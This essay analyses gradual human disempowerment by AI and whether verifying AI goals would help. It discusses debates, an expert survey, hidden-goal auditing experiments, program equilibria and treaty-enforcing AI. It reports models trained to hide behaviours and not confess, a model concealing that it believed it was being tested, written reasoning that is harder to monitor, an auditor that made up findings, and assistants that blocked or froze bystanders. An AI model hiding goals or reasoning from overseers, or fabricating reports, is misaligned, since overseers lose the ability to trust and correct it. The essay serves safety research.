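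Kulveit replied to Davidson that the convincing versions of the argument hold even if AI is aligned in the ordinary sense. By "aligned" he meant that the AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and settles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He agreed that the argument would fail if "aligned" meant doing what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection.

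Davidson answered that even by the ordinary standard, he worried much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI. But another participant pointed out that AI that met this standard wouldn't seek power against its developer's wishes, so there would be little reason to fear an AI takeover either. The fair comparison for gradual disempowerment is with the other dangers that remain when AI is aligned, such as a coup by people whose AI systems obey them.

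Who loses control matters as much as the standard of alignment, and the answers combine roughly as follows:

| What "aligned" requires | Could most people lose control? | Could everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| The system follows instructions and answers questions honestly | Yes | Yes, if its principals knowingly trade control away |
| It serves its principal's long-run interests | Yes, if the principal's interests differ from theirs | Only if principals fail to agree, or they and their systems make a terrible mistake |
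| It serves what humanity would want on reflection | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

The phrase "trying to do what its principal wants" could describe either of the first two rows. Critch's automated chief executive fits the first row but not the second, so Critch could call it highly aligned while Christiano called it misaligned.

The middle column is easier to defend. A government can take good care of its leaders and neglect everyone else without any faulty technology. Davidson calls this a real route to concentrated power, different from a coup because nobody has to seize anything. It may not matter much to someone who has lost all influence that a few dozen others still have some, but it affects the remedy, because those few dozen could share power again if something made them want to.

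### Systems that serve the institution

Kulveit's main reply was that the people nominally in charge may have little say. Most AI systems will work for companies, ministries and other organisations, and he expects them to be aligned with the organisation's interests. Chief executives and prime ministers already spend much of their time doing what their office requires, often while believing they chose it.

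Kulveit poses a dilemma about government AI. If the systems serve the American state in general, officials may end up approving whatever the systems propose, leaving no particular person with real power. If they serve the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, which citizens and the rest of the state would resist. Kulveit thinks people often say that AI will be "aligned" without saying which of these they mean.

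Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice what was happening and change the systems' goals. Another critic thought it would be strangely self-defeating to put an AI in charge of an organisation and tell it to serve the organisation's mission rather than the people who run it. In any case, a company's stated purpose is to benefit its shareholders, and a state's is supposed to include protecting its people.

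Assuming that the principal has read and approved each system's goals sharpens this dispute. Even when the principal is an organisation, some person has to read and approve the goals, and the critics are right that few people would approve goals that take away their own power.

However, the people who agree to give up control may not be the ones who lose by it. Suppose a pension fund's trustees appoint an AI manager in 2030 and, to stop future trustees from raiding the fund, require a court's permission to change its instructions. By 2050 all the original trustees have retired, and the new ones can read the manager's goals but can't change them without the court's permission, even if the goals no longer suit anyone. People write constitutions and charitable trusts this way for good reasons. But if automated organisations held most of the economy on such terms, living people could have very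 little control over it, even though every goal would be public and someone would once have approved each one.

This seems to be the best version of Kulveit's reply, but it still falls short of a catastrophe that nobody can stop. Legislatures can rewrite the law on trusts, and they would have an obvious reason to. They would fail only if they also depended on the organisations they were trying to change, so the scenario requires people to lose control of several institutions at about the same time.

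### What kings lost, and to whom

Kulveit's example of a person with a title but no power is the British monarch. The critic who objected that kings had lost their power through violence thought persuasion also played a part. Most of the best writers were commoners, and some of the kings and aristocrats who read them were sincerely persuaded to give up part of their power. AI systems that produce most of what powerful people read might similarly persuade them to hand over control.

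But the critic suggested that the court of Louis XVI put up with Voltaire's opinions because no equally witty writer was available to flatter it. AI could make wit plentiful. If 1% of the systems writing for the public argued for keeping people in charge, they might be nearly as entertaining as the other 99%, and readers could choose the message they preferred. The critic also thought Voltaire succeeded partly because he was right, and hoped open argument would persuade people to give up power only when they should.

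Another commenter argued that medieval kings depended on landowners and nobles, who accepted a royal court because it settled their disputes with less bloodshed. When kings later gained nearly absolute power, that reason for having a king disappeared. On this account, a ruler is safe while other powerful people need the office, much as workers have leverage while employers need their labour.

The history therefore supports part of Kulveit's claim. People at the head of an institution can keep their title but lose their power without anyone deceiving them. In all these cases, though, the power went to other people, who wanted it and often fought for it, so kings are a poor precedent for a world in which nobody has power.

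### Deals that cost control later

One of Kulveit's co-authors answered Davidson's question about the people at the top more directly, saying that they might agree to lose control. A leader could accept a hundred years of wealth and power, after which the leader's AI would run everything as it pleased. Leaders who refused might fall behind those who accepted and lose their position long before the hundred years were up.

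Even a small gain in power can make such a deal attractive. Suppose a leader values each future year 3% less than the year before. Everything after the first century is then worth about 5% of the total, so 5.5% more power during that century would make up for losing all of it afterwards. A leader who expects to die in 30 years, or to face an election in four, might accept even less.

Davidson said that this story assumes misaligned AI, because a leader could hand power to an aligned system that would keep representing the leader's interests. The co-author disagreed, arguing that circumstances may offer people only bad trade-offs, and that aligned systems might perform so much worse than others that competitors wouldn't use them, even if everyone knew how to build them.

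Davidson has the better argument about what "misaligned" means. A system that does as it pleases after a hundred years is no longer trying to do what its principal wants. Yet its goals are not hidden, since the leader read them and signed the deal. This scenario therefore depends on misaligned AI but not on hidden goals, and the same is true of Critch's chief executive if one accepts Christiano's description of it. Proof of a system's goals would protect a leader from being tricked into such a deal, but the leader could still choose it.

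The deal makes sense only if a system that serves its owner for a century and then stops is more useful during that century than one that never stops. This is the weak point, because the co-author expects aligned AI to have drawbacks in general but gives no reason why permanent loyalty in particular should make a system less useful.

Leaders who all wanted to avoid these deals would still have to agree on who gives up what. The co-author pointed out that there is often no obviously right way to divide the gains from cooperation, so talks can fail even when every side would benefit. This is a better objection to Davidson's confidence than the hundred-year deal because it doesn't depend on unusual short-sightedness, and ordinary negotiations regularly break down for this reason.

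### Disasters that nobody survives in charge

In the scenarios so far, the powerful lose control by giving it up. They could also lose it in a disaster that ruins everyone, including them.

One participant in the 2021 debate imagined two governments that hand military decisions to AI systems. The systems are loyal and honest but worse at crisis bargaining than anyone realises. Each advises its government to threaten automatic retaliation, explains why, and expects the threat to keep the peace. Both governments agree, but a crisis then triggers both threats, and the war moves too fast for anyone to stop.

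A critic doubted that leaders would hand over their weapons so completely to systems that couldn't foresee this. The participant answered that leaders might trust the systems for having done well at other tasks, and that once a war had begun, taking back control could look more dangerous than leaving the systems to fight.

This scenario meets Davidson's first two conditions, because no system is misaligned and the leaders lose everything too. Its plausibility depends on how well people can test AI for a crisis that has never happened. A system can practise on thousands of simulated wars, but if all the simulations are wrong about how a frightened enemy behaves, it will do well in them and fail in a real war.

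*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an accumulative catastrophe, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. Most writing on existential risk from AI is instead about a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system causes one overwhelming event.

The paper's example scenario is set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and tailored propaganda have destroyed trust in public information. Household devices are easy to hack, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Countries are too divided and distrustful to respond together, and regional conflicts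 grow into larger wars.

No system in this story needs goals of its own, but people do a lot of deliberate harm. Criminals hack the devices, propagandists make the fakes, and somebody launches the final attack, so the story as told is largely about misuse. The general argument doesn't depend on misuse, because a solar storm or a faulty software update could also bring down a weakened power grid.

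Gradual damage can raise the risk of collapse even if the shocks never get worse. Suppose a serious shock arrives once a decade and a healthy society has a 1% chance of failing to recover from each one. Over a century, the chance of collapse is about 10%. If mistrust and fragile infrastructure raise the chance of failing to recover from each shock to 10%, the chance of collapse over a century rises to 65%.

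Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread fast, but not that it would be permanent. Most economies recovered, partly because connected countries could share vaccines and supplies. The claim that collapse would be irreversible is the least supported part of the argument.

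A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting causes. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and calls for monitoring across different sectors and simulations to test the idea. Until somebody runs those simulations, there is no good way to say how likely the accumulative path is. But Davidson's strongest point, that he expects the powerful to see the danger in time and protect themselves, doesn't rule it out, because a society that is slowly becoming fragile may look much like a healthy one until the shock arrives.

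### What 272 experts expected

A survey gives some idea of how specialists compare these dangers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk, and each expert rated only the risks they knew about. In this Delphi study, experts answered anonymously, saw one another's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

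For each risk, they estimated the chance of a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as they were, and again if they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the danger:

| Risk | No new measures | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | about 17% | 9% |
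| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts considered two largely structural risks about as likely to cause catastrophe as misalignment. The estimates are too close to rank the three risks, since the 95% interval for competitive dynamics alone runs from 12% to 21.6%.

"Catastrophe" here includes outcomes much less severe than permanent loss of control. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would more than $100 billion in financial losses. A bad enough cyberattack could cause losses that large and leave every government in place. The definition also includes authoritarian rule that people can't undo, which is closer to the subject, but the published averages don't separate it from the rest.

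The percentages are probably too high as well. Even with practical measures, the experts gave every one of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophe. If the risks were independent, that would mean at least a 71% chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures this way, because the risks overlap and one event could count under several headings. They also note that specialists tend to give higher odds of extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried.

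Nobody asked the experts whether structural risks need misaligned AI to become catastrophic, and the survey's definitions don't fully separate the two. It describes competitive dynamics as a race that makes developers more likely to release "unsafe and error-prone systems". An expert who feared that a hurried company would release a misaligned model could reasonably have counted that as competition. The 16.6% therefore can't settle the argument between Christiano and Critch, since both think competition makes misaligned AI more likely.

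Power centralisation is a clearer case, because its definition mentions only power and resources concentrating among those who own or can use powerful AI. The experts also expected it to be harder to reduce, with practical measures cutting their estimate by only about two fifths, compared with more than half for competition. One expert's explanation was that the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to collect its benefits, which they can do with systems that work as intended.

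## What would verifying every system's goals change?

Nobody can yet tell reliably what an advanced AI system is trying to do, and two leading research teams no longer make a complete answer their main aim. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years working toward a full account of the mechanisms inside models. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Smith and co-authors explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

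### How well can people find hidden goals today?

The simplest way to check on a model is to read its written reasoning, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects other useful methods could get worse too. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), researchers still poorly understand the limits of many monitoring techniques.

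Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe this activity in words and another copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. When Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction, so a description could contain the information the second copy needs to reconstruct the activity and still mislead a person.

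Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

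The investigator included the right answer among its guesses in 35.5% of runs when it used only ordinary conversation. The best extra tool, in which another AI wrote many fragments of text for the model to continue, raised this to 58%. On the hardest group of models, the average across tools was only 22%, and no tool beat conversation by more than about two percentage points. Tools that look inside the model helped with some easy cases but slightly hurt results on the models trained most strongly against confessing. One tool meant to make models more honest led them to admit to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads.

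Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden goal, and that an auditor finds it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A clean audit then lowers the chance of a hidden goal from 10% to about 4.5%. If the auditor finds hidden goals only 22% of the time, the chance falls to about 8%. Repeating the audit helps less than running independent audits would, because the same tools tend to miss the same models. An investigator using only conversation found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs.

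These figures may understate what auditors can do, since the investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same model until it audited about as well as the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, though in their first attempts it learned to make up alarming findings. But Sheshadri and colleagues point out that a planted behaviour may be easier to find than a goal that arises by accident during training. A real auditor also wouldn't know which of ten guesses was right.

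Perfect verification is therefore a long way off. What it would change depends on who can do the verifying.

### Reading one's own systems

In private inspection, a principal can verify the goals of its own systems but nobody else's. A company that could do this would know that none of its agents was secretly working against it. It could also trust an agent's advice to the extent that the agent was competent, provided the company had asked for an honest adviser rather than a flattering one.

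Verification would help most where AI systems build other AI systems. In the debate about gradual disempowerment, one participant imagined an honest system telling its owners that it could build a successor to keep them ahead of their competitors, but with only a 90% chance that the successor would be aligned. The owners might well agree. If they took the same risk with seven successors in a row, the chance that all seven were aligned would be 48%. With private inspection, they could read the goals of each system before using it and scrap any misaligned successor, losing time and computing power but not control.

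The same participant expected thorough checks to stay expensive even if developers learned how to align AI. If inspecting a new system takes a month, a company that skips the inspection gains a month on rivals that inspect, and it does so with every generation. Competition could then lead people to approve systems without checking their goals, just as it leads boards to cancel meetings. The cost and speed of inspection may therefore matter almost as much as its accuracy.

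Private inspection also does not change a rival's incentives. A board with proof that its AI chief executive is loyal still loses business to faster companies if it insists on approving every decision. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, firms automate too many jobs even though they understand their machines perfectly.

### Programs that read each other

In mutual inspection, rivals can verify each other's systems too. This can change the incentives themselves, as a small example shows. Two companies each decide whether to keep people approving their AI's important decisions. One company's profit, in millions of dollars, depends on both choices:

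| | The rival keeps approval | The rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps approval | 3 | 0 |
| The company drops it | 5 | 1 |

Each company earns $2 million more by dropping approval if its rival keeps it, and $1 million more if its rival drops it. Both therefore drop it and earn $1 million each, although they would have earned $3 million each if both had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round neither company can later punish the other for breaking its word.

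Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, found a solution in which each company hands the decision to a program that can read the other company's program before choosing. Suppose both companies submit the same program, which keeps approval if the other program is word for word identical to it and otherwise drops approval. Both programs then keep approval, and each company earns $3 million. If one company submits anything else, its rival's program drops approval. The company that switched can then earn at most $1 million, so it has no reason to switch.

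The companies still care only about their own profits and play only once, but each can now read and rely on the other's commitment: "I will if you will." Tennenholtz calls the result a program equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by submitting a different program.

Requiring an exact match makes cooperation fragile, because one extra space in either program's text would make both withhold approval. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that don't need to match. Roughly, each one looks for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. A theorem in logic guarantees that two such programs will both find a proof rather than wait for each other forever. A program that always defects can't exploit them, because there is no proof that it will cooperate.

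Reading code has worked less well in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code before playing the prisoner's dilemma. Analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Language models may do better. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the best models scored over 85% on a test of reasoning about programs in such games. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* has players write their strategies in prose instead of code, and a language model interprets them. But a company using this method would have to trust the interpreting model, whose billions of numbers are far harder to read than a page of prose.

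Even perfect reading doesn't guarantee a good result. Two programs that always drop approval are also in equilibrium, since neither company could gain by changing its own program alone. An unequal bargain can also be stable. Suppose one company's program always keeps approval while the other's keeps it only half the time. On average, the first company earns $1.5 million and the second $4 million. If the first company departs from the bargain, the second company's program drops approval, and the first company earns at most $1 million.

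Tennenholtz proves a general version of this. Players whose programs can read each other's code can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as they could secure even if all the others tried to hurt them. Mutual inspection makes many more agreements possible, but the players still have to choose one. The result also guarantees very little to a player who could secure very little alone. People whose work nobody needs would be in that position if they had no votes or other rights to protect them.

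### Verifying a promise

Suppose the two companies can read each other's goals, but not how the systems will respond to each other. Each finds that the rival's system is trying to maximise its owner's profit. In the game above, a profit-seeking rival drops approval whatever the company does, so each has confirmed what it feared. Knowing a rival's goal can even remove the last reason for restraint, the hope that the rival might be more generous than it looked.

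The companies need to verify a commitment, meaning a rule for how each system will respond to the other's actions, and to know that the rule will stay in force. In Tennenholtz's model, the computer runs exactly the program each side submitted. But a real company could show inspectors one system and use another, run a second system in an undeclared data centre, or overrule the system after the inspectors leave.

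A rival can't rely on a company's commitment if the company's own people can quietly overrule their system and cancel it. Preventing them from doing so would mean giving up some human control now to protect human approval of future decisions. A notice period would help. If either company could leave the agreement after giving 30 days' notice, its people could still change their minds, but they would gain nothing by surprise, because the rival could drop human approval on the same day.

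Companies would not want competitors to see how their best models work, so an outside inspector would probably have to examine each company's models and report only whether the agreed rule was in force. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes an early step in this direction, called "embedded evaluation", in which independent evaluators work inside a developer and test its safety claims, such as the claim that monitors cover every setting in which the company uses AI agents internally. A rival would also want to know that the inspection covered everything, because a company could break the rule in a data centre the inspector never saw.

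The evaluators have announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Testing one company's monitors with its cooperation is still far from giving competitors proof they can rely on. American companies that went further would also risk an antitrust suit.

### Why well-informed rivals can still fight

States don't need an antitrust waiver to make a deal, but they have a much longer history than AI companies of failing to reach one. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states ever fight when war harms both sides so much. In an example like the one in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Strongland and Weakville dispute land worth 100. Strongland has an 80% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 from fighting, whoever wins. Strongland can therefore expect 70 from a war and Weakville 10, so both would do better with any peaceful division that gives Strongland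 between 70 and 90.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* gives essentially two reasons why rational leaders might miss such a bargain. One is that states know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals don't, and have reasons to lie about them. If Weakville has a secret defence that makes the odds even, it expects 40 from a war and will refuse anything less. Strongland still expects 70, so together they demand more than the land is worth. Weakville could tell Strongland about the defence, but it would say the same if it were bluffing, and demonstrating the defence might show Strongland how to defeat it.

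Verified AI could help a great deal here. Both states could give their secrets to a system that each had inspected, and the system could report only the odds of victory. Weakville would get a better offer without revealing how its defence worked. No two hostile states now trust any machine enough to do this, but only mutual inspection could bring this benefit.

The other reason is that a state may be unable to commit to a bargain both sides would prefer to war. Suppose Strongland will have much better AI next year and would then be certain to win. Once that happens, it can demand all the land, and Weakville will give in because a hopeless war would leave it 10 worse off. If Weakville attacks now, it can expect to end up with 10. Strongland would promise Weakville 15 forever to avoid the war, but next year it will have no reason to keep the promise. The land will produce income for decades,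 so one more year of that income isn't enough to make Weakville wait.

Neither side lacks information in this example. If Weakville read the goals of every system in Strongland and found that they all loyally served Strongland's interests, it would have even more reason to attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both of Fearon's problems, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops AI far more capable than people.

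Strongland could avoid the war if it could build its promise into systems that its later leaders couldn't retrain, and if it let Weakville check those systems. Binding itself this way is a lot to ask of a government about to become dominant. But Strongland would gain too, because it would keep 85 instead of the 70 it expects to have after a war.

### AI advisers, negotiators and enforcers

People who are hopeful about verified AI expect it to help solve these problems. A critic of the gradual disempowerment argument was very sceptical that people would have trustworthy AI advisers and never consult them. The critic thought that if these advisers said a way of running a government or company would end with nobody in control, the people in charge would choose another way. Davidson's doubts about everyone losing control rest partly on the same hope.

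One reply was that an organisation spending days or weeks discussing advice will lose to one that lets AI decide. The critic answered, as in the dispute over the two competing teams, that people could hand over nearly all the decisions and still control how the profits were spent.

Another sceptic asked whether an honest assistant's help would depend on who was asking. The assistant might tell a citizen that society was on a path to disempowerment and that only sweeping reform of the government could prevent it. But if people loyal to that government supervised the assistant, it might add that it couldn't help with anything that would destabilise the state, leaving the citizen with an accurate warning but little help in acting on it.

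Verified advisers might also be poor at this kind of forecasting, since private inspection would show only that they were trying to help. Some people argue that if aligned AI can't see how to prevent a gradual loss of control, humans certainly won't, so they should work on something else. Others think companies may build AI that is excellent at profitable tasks but weak at predicting slow social change, because there is little training data on such changes and few customers pay for the skill. People would then have to do some of that thinking themselves.

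Another hope is to build AI that acts as an extension of its user. Its supporters compare it to prosthetic legs, which strengthen a person, rather than a sedan chair, which carries the person around. They call a system "corrigible" if it behaves like part of a larger agent and has no plans of its own. They argue that if everyone had such a system, everyone's influence would grow and nobody would gradually lose control. They concede that the idea is still conceptual.

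A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that even fully aligned personal representatives might fail to solve collective problems in people's favour. Giving everyone in a crowd stronger legs doesn't move the people at the back forward. The co-author imagined several small states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might end the race, or they might commit their states to threats before the others could. Less sophisticated diplomats might also reject a complicated power-sharing deal for fear that it would eventually leave their states with no power.

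Suppose two of these states are in a dispute. If both back down, each gets 3. If only one holds firm, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both hold firm, they go to war and each loses 100. A diplomat that can prove it will hold firm whatever happens leaves the other state a choice between gaining 1 and losing 100, so the other state backs down. Each diplomat therefore has a reason to be the first to commit, and if both commit at the same moment, the states go to war.

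Mutual inspection can make this race more dangerous because it lets each side verify threats that would otherwise frighten no one. Similarly, Cobben and colleagues found that AI advisers were more likely to end a game of Chicken in disaster when they could sign contracts. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, being able to make binding commitments helps both sides. Whether states should want their AI systems to be able to make such commitments therefore depends on which game they are in, and a real crisis may contain both.

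The co-author was unsure and thought much of the disagreement depended on whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. The evidence is thin. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* cites a test in which models that reasoned better defected more readily in one-off games. Fish and colleagues cite a study in which human managers with stronger cognitive skills were better at keeping prices high together over time. One reasonable reading is that intelligence helps people cooperate when they will meet again and can detect cheating, and helps them cheat when those conditions don't hold. A race that could leave one state permanently dominant is closer to the one-off game.

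The managers' success was also bad for their customers. As AI makes cooperation easier, the parties already involved may benefit most. The co-author compared the rest of humanity to monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a city of people. Some monkeys have human representatives who sincerely look after them, but other people in the city care only about their own growth. Because the representatives have to spend time on the monkeys' needs, they gradually become a small, poor part of the city. Even monkeys with savings eventually have to sell their land, and then rent bankrupts them.

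The analogy assumes part of what it is meant to show. Many people in the city work for no monkey, whereas every verified AI system has a principal. If everyone in the city represented some monkey, the few monkeys with the best representatives could end up controlling the forest, but the representatives themselves could not. Most of the monkeys would still have good reason to fear that concentration of power.

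AI might also enforce agreements. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the most advanced American and Chinese systems design a new one called Consensus-1. Its main purpose is to enforce the treaty between the two sides, which overrides any later orders or attempts to retrain it. A shared enforcer has a practical advantage over inspecting everything a rival owns. It doesn't need to contain either side's secrets, so both sides can help build it and examine every part.

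An AI with verified goals that enforced a treaty between two governments would still need enough power to stop a violator, perhaps through control of the chips that both sides use. Neither government could then easily stop the AI, so a mistake in the treaty would be very hard to correct, even if the AI fully understood what its designers had meant. Allowing amendments that both governments approve would solve much of this problem, but it would not help citizens who disagreed with both governments.

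### A helpful assistant and a bystander

An experiment shows how an assistant with a known goal can harm somebody else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated small rooms, each a 5-by-5 grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each try to reach a target square, which then reappears somewhere else. An AI assistant learns to help the user, and its reward doesn't depend on the bystander.

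Yang and colleagues measured how much control the bystander had by asking how far its next three actions determined where things ended up. Suppose someone can choose among four moves that lead to four different places. Their choice then has a large effect. If a box or a closed door means that all four moves end in the same place, it has none. (The formal measure is the mutual information between actions and later states, which would be 2 bits in the first case and 0 in the second if the person chose each move equally often.)

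They compared each trained assistant with one that acted at random. Two kinds of training gave different results. In one, the assistant tried to increase the user's own control over the room. In the other, it worked out which square the user wanted to reach and helped with that. Each figure below is the share of 100 randomly generated rooms in which the bystander had less control than with the random assistant:

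| What the assistant can do | It increases the user's control | It helps with the user's target |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. In one room, an assistant pushed boxes toward the bystander's target and then stood on the target for the rest of the session. In another, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant never moved it because freeing the bystander did nothing for the user. Assistants that could freeze the bystander often did so when it moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that an assistant focused on the user's target treated the bystander's movements as interference. An assistant that was increasing the user's control already expected the bystander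 to move at random, so it had less reason to freeze it.

More capable assistants did not always do more harm. Letting the assistant move any box reduced the rate from 56% to 31% under one kind of training, probably because it found more ways to help the user without getting in anyone's way. But as the last row shows, a small difference in what counts as helping can matter a great deal once an assistant has power over other people.

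The experiment has clear limits. The bystander never learned to respond, whereas real people complain or sue. The random assistant is also a strange baseline, because moving boxes at random sometimes frees a trapped bystander, so some of the "harm" is a failure to help. The percentages are shares of rooms and don't show how much control the bystander lost in each.

Even so, private inspection would not have prevented any of the harm. The user could read the assistant's goal, find it exactly as promised and approve it. When Yang and colleagues rewarded the assistant for the bystander's control as well as the user's, the bystander gained control in about half of the 106 rooms where a user-only assistant had reduced it, with no significant effect in the rest. But the user reached fewer targets, so a user choosing between the two assistants would have a reason to pick the one that ignored the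 bystander.

If the bystander could also read the assistant's goal, it would know why someone was standing on its target, but it would still have nothing to offer them in return for moving. Unlike companies in a prisoner's dilemma, which can each threaten to drop approval, the bystander in these rooms can't threaten anything. It would need a rule that users had to obey, such as a building regulation against blocking doors, and inspection could then help enforce it.

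### When verification makes things worse

Proof that a system is loyal can encourage people to hand over too much to it. In the earlier example, the boards of ten companies compete by holding fewer meetings with their AI chief executives. Suppose each board's meetings are worth $6 million a year, $3 million from catching honest mistakes and $3 million from catching sabotage. If only one board dropped its meetings, it would win just $5 million of business, so every board keeps them.

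Now that private inspection rules out sabotage, the meetings are worth only $3 million, so each board drops them to win the $5 million. Because all ten do this, no business changes hands, and every company loses $3 million a year to mistakes that its meetings used to catch. Each company is worse off than it was before anyone could read a system's goals. But if sabotage that the meetings missed had also been costing each company more than $3 million a year, verification would leave them all better off overall.

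Verifying goals could also weaken human review inside a single organisation. Reviewers already have little reason to keep checking a system that almost never fails, and a certificate showing that its goals are sound would give them even less. The certificate would be accurate, but the system could still misread an X-ray. Organisations could reduce this danger by telling staff plainly that goal verification covers only what a system is trying to do, though they would still have an incentive to save money on checking.

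Verification also strengthens whoever gives the orders. Suppose a ruler would gain 10 by using automated police to crush a protest and lose 90 if the police refused. The order is worth giving only if the chance that they obey is above 90%. A ruler who puts that chance at 85% would hold back, but would go ahead if verifying the system's goals raised the estimate to 99%. Human soldiers sometimes protect people because nobody can be sure what they will do, and a machine whose goals can't be verified might do the same by accident.

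This doesn't make hidden goals a good safeguard. A police force of AI systems with unreadable goals might fire on a crowd that the government had told it to protect. Private inspection would also help a legitimate government discover whether an insider at an AI company had planted a secret loyalty in its systems, as Sheshadri and colleagues did in some of their models. Private inspection therefore removes one route to a coup but makes another easier. The better safeguard is a system that refuses certain orders from anyone and whose goals can be read by courts and legislators, not only by the ruler.

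Mutual inspection could also help sellers collude. In Lee's simulated market, sellers could keep prices at the monopoly level only if they noticed price cuts quickly and retaliated. If their programs could read each other, each seller could submit one that charged $2.05 when all four programs matched and $1.33 when they didn't. No seller would then gain by cutting its price even once. Because mutual inspection would let sellers overcharge customers as well as let two AI companies keep people in charge, any law that permitted it would have to specify what the companies could agree on.

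A single method of verification could become a shared weakness too. If every hospital, bank and ministry used the same tool to approve its systems, a kind of goal that the tool couldn't detect would get past all of them. Perfect verification would not have this problem, but the tools of 2026 tend to miss the same models repeatedly, which is a good reason to develop several that work in different ways.

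### The effect on each mechanism

The effects of inspection differ widely among the five mechanisms, and for most of them mutual inspection helps only when people also agree on what to do with the information:

| Mechanism | What private inspection changes | What mutual inspection changes |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive delegation | It removes the danger of sabotage, but rivals still gain by delegating, and delegating now looks safer | Rivals can enforce a pact to keep people in charge, if they can verify lasting commitments as well as goals |
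| Fading human checks | Nobody has to look for sabotage, but reviewers have even less reason to look for honest mistakes | Rivals can confirm that each still requires human approval, but not how carefully anyone reads |
| Correlated failure | Very little, because systems with approved goals can share the same blind spot | Organisations can discover that they depend on the same model or data, but somebody still has to accept a less popular system |
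| Harmful interaction | Very little, because each program is already doing what its owner wants | Owners can test their programs together and find feedback loops, but sellers can also collude more easily |
| Loss of people's leverage | Systems stay loyal to their owners and rulers, who then need other people even less | Powerful parties can make binding deals with one another, while people without leverage still need votes and legal rights |
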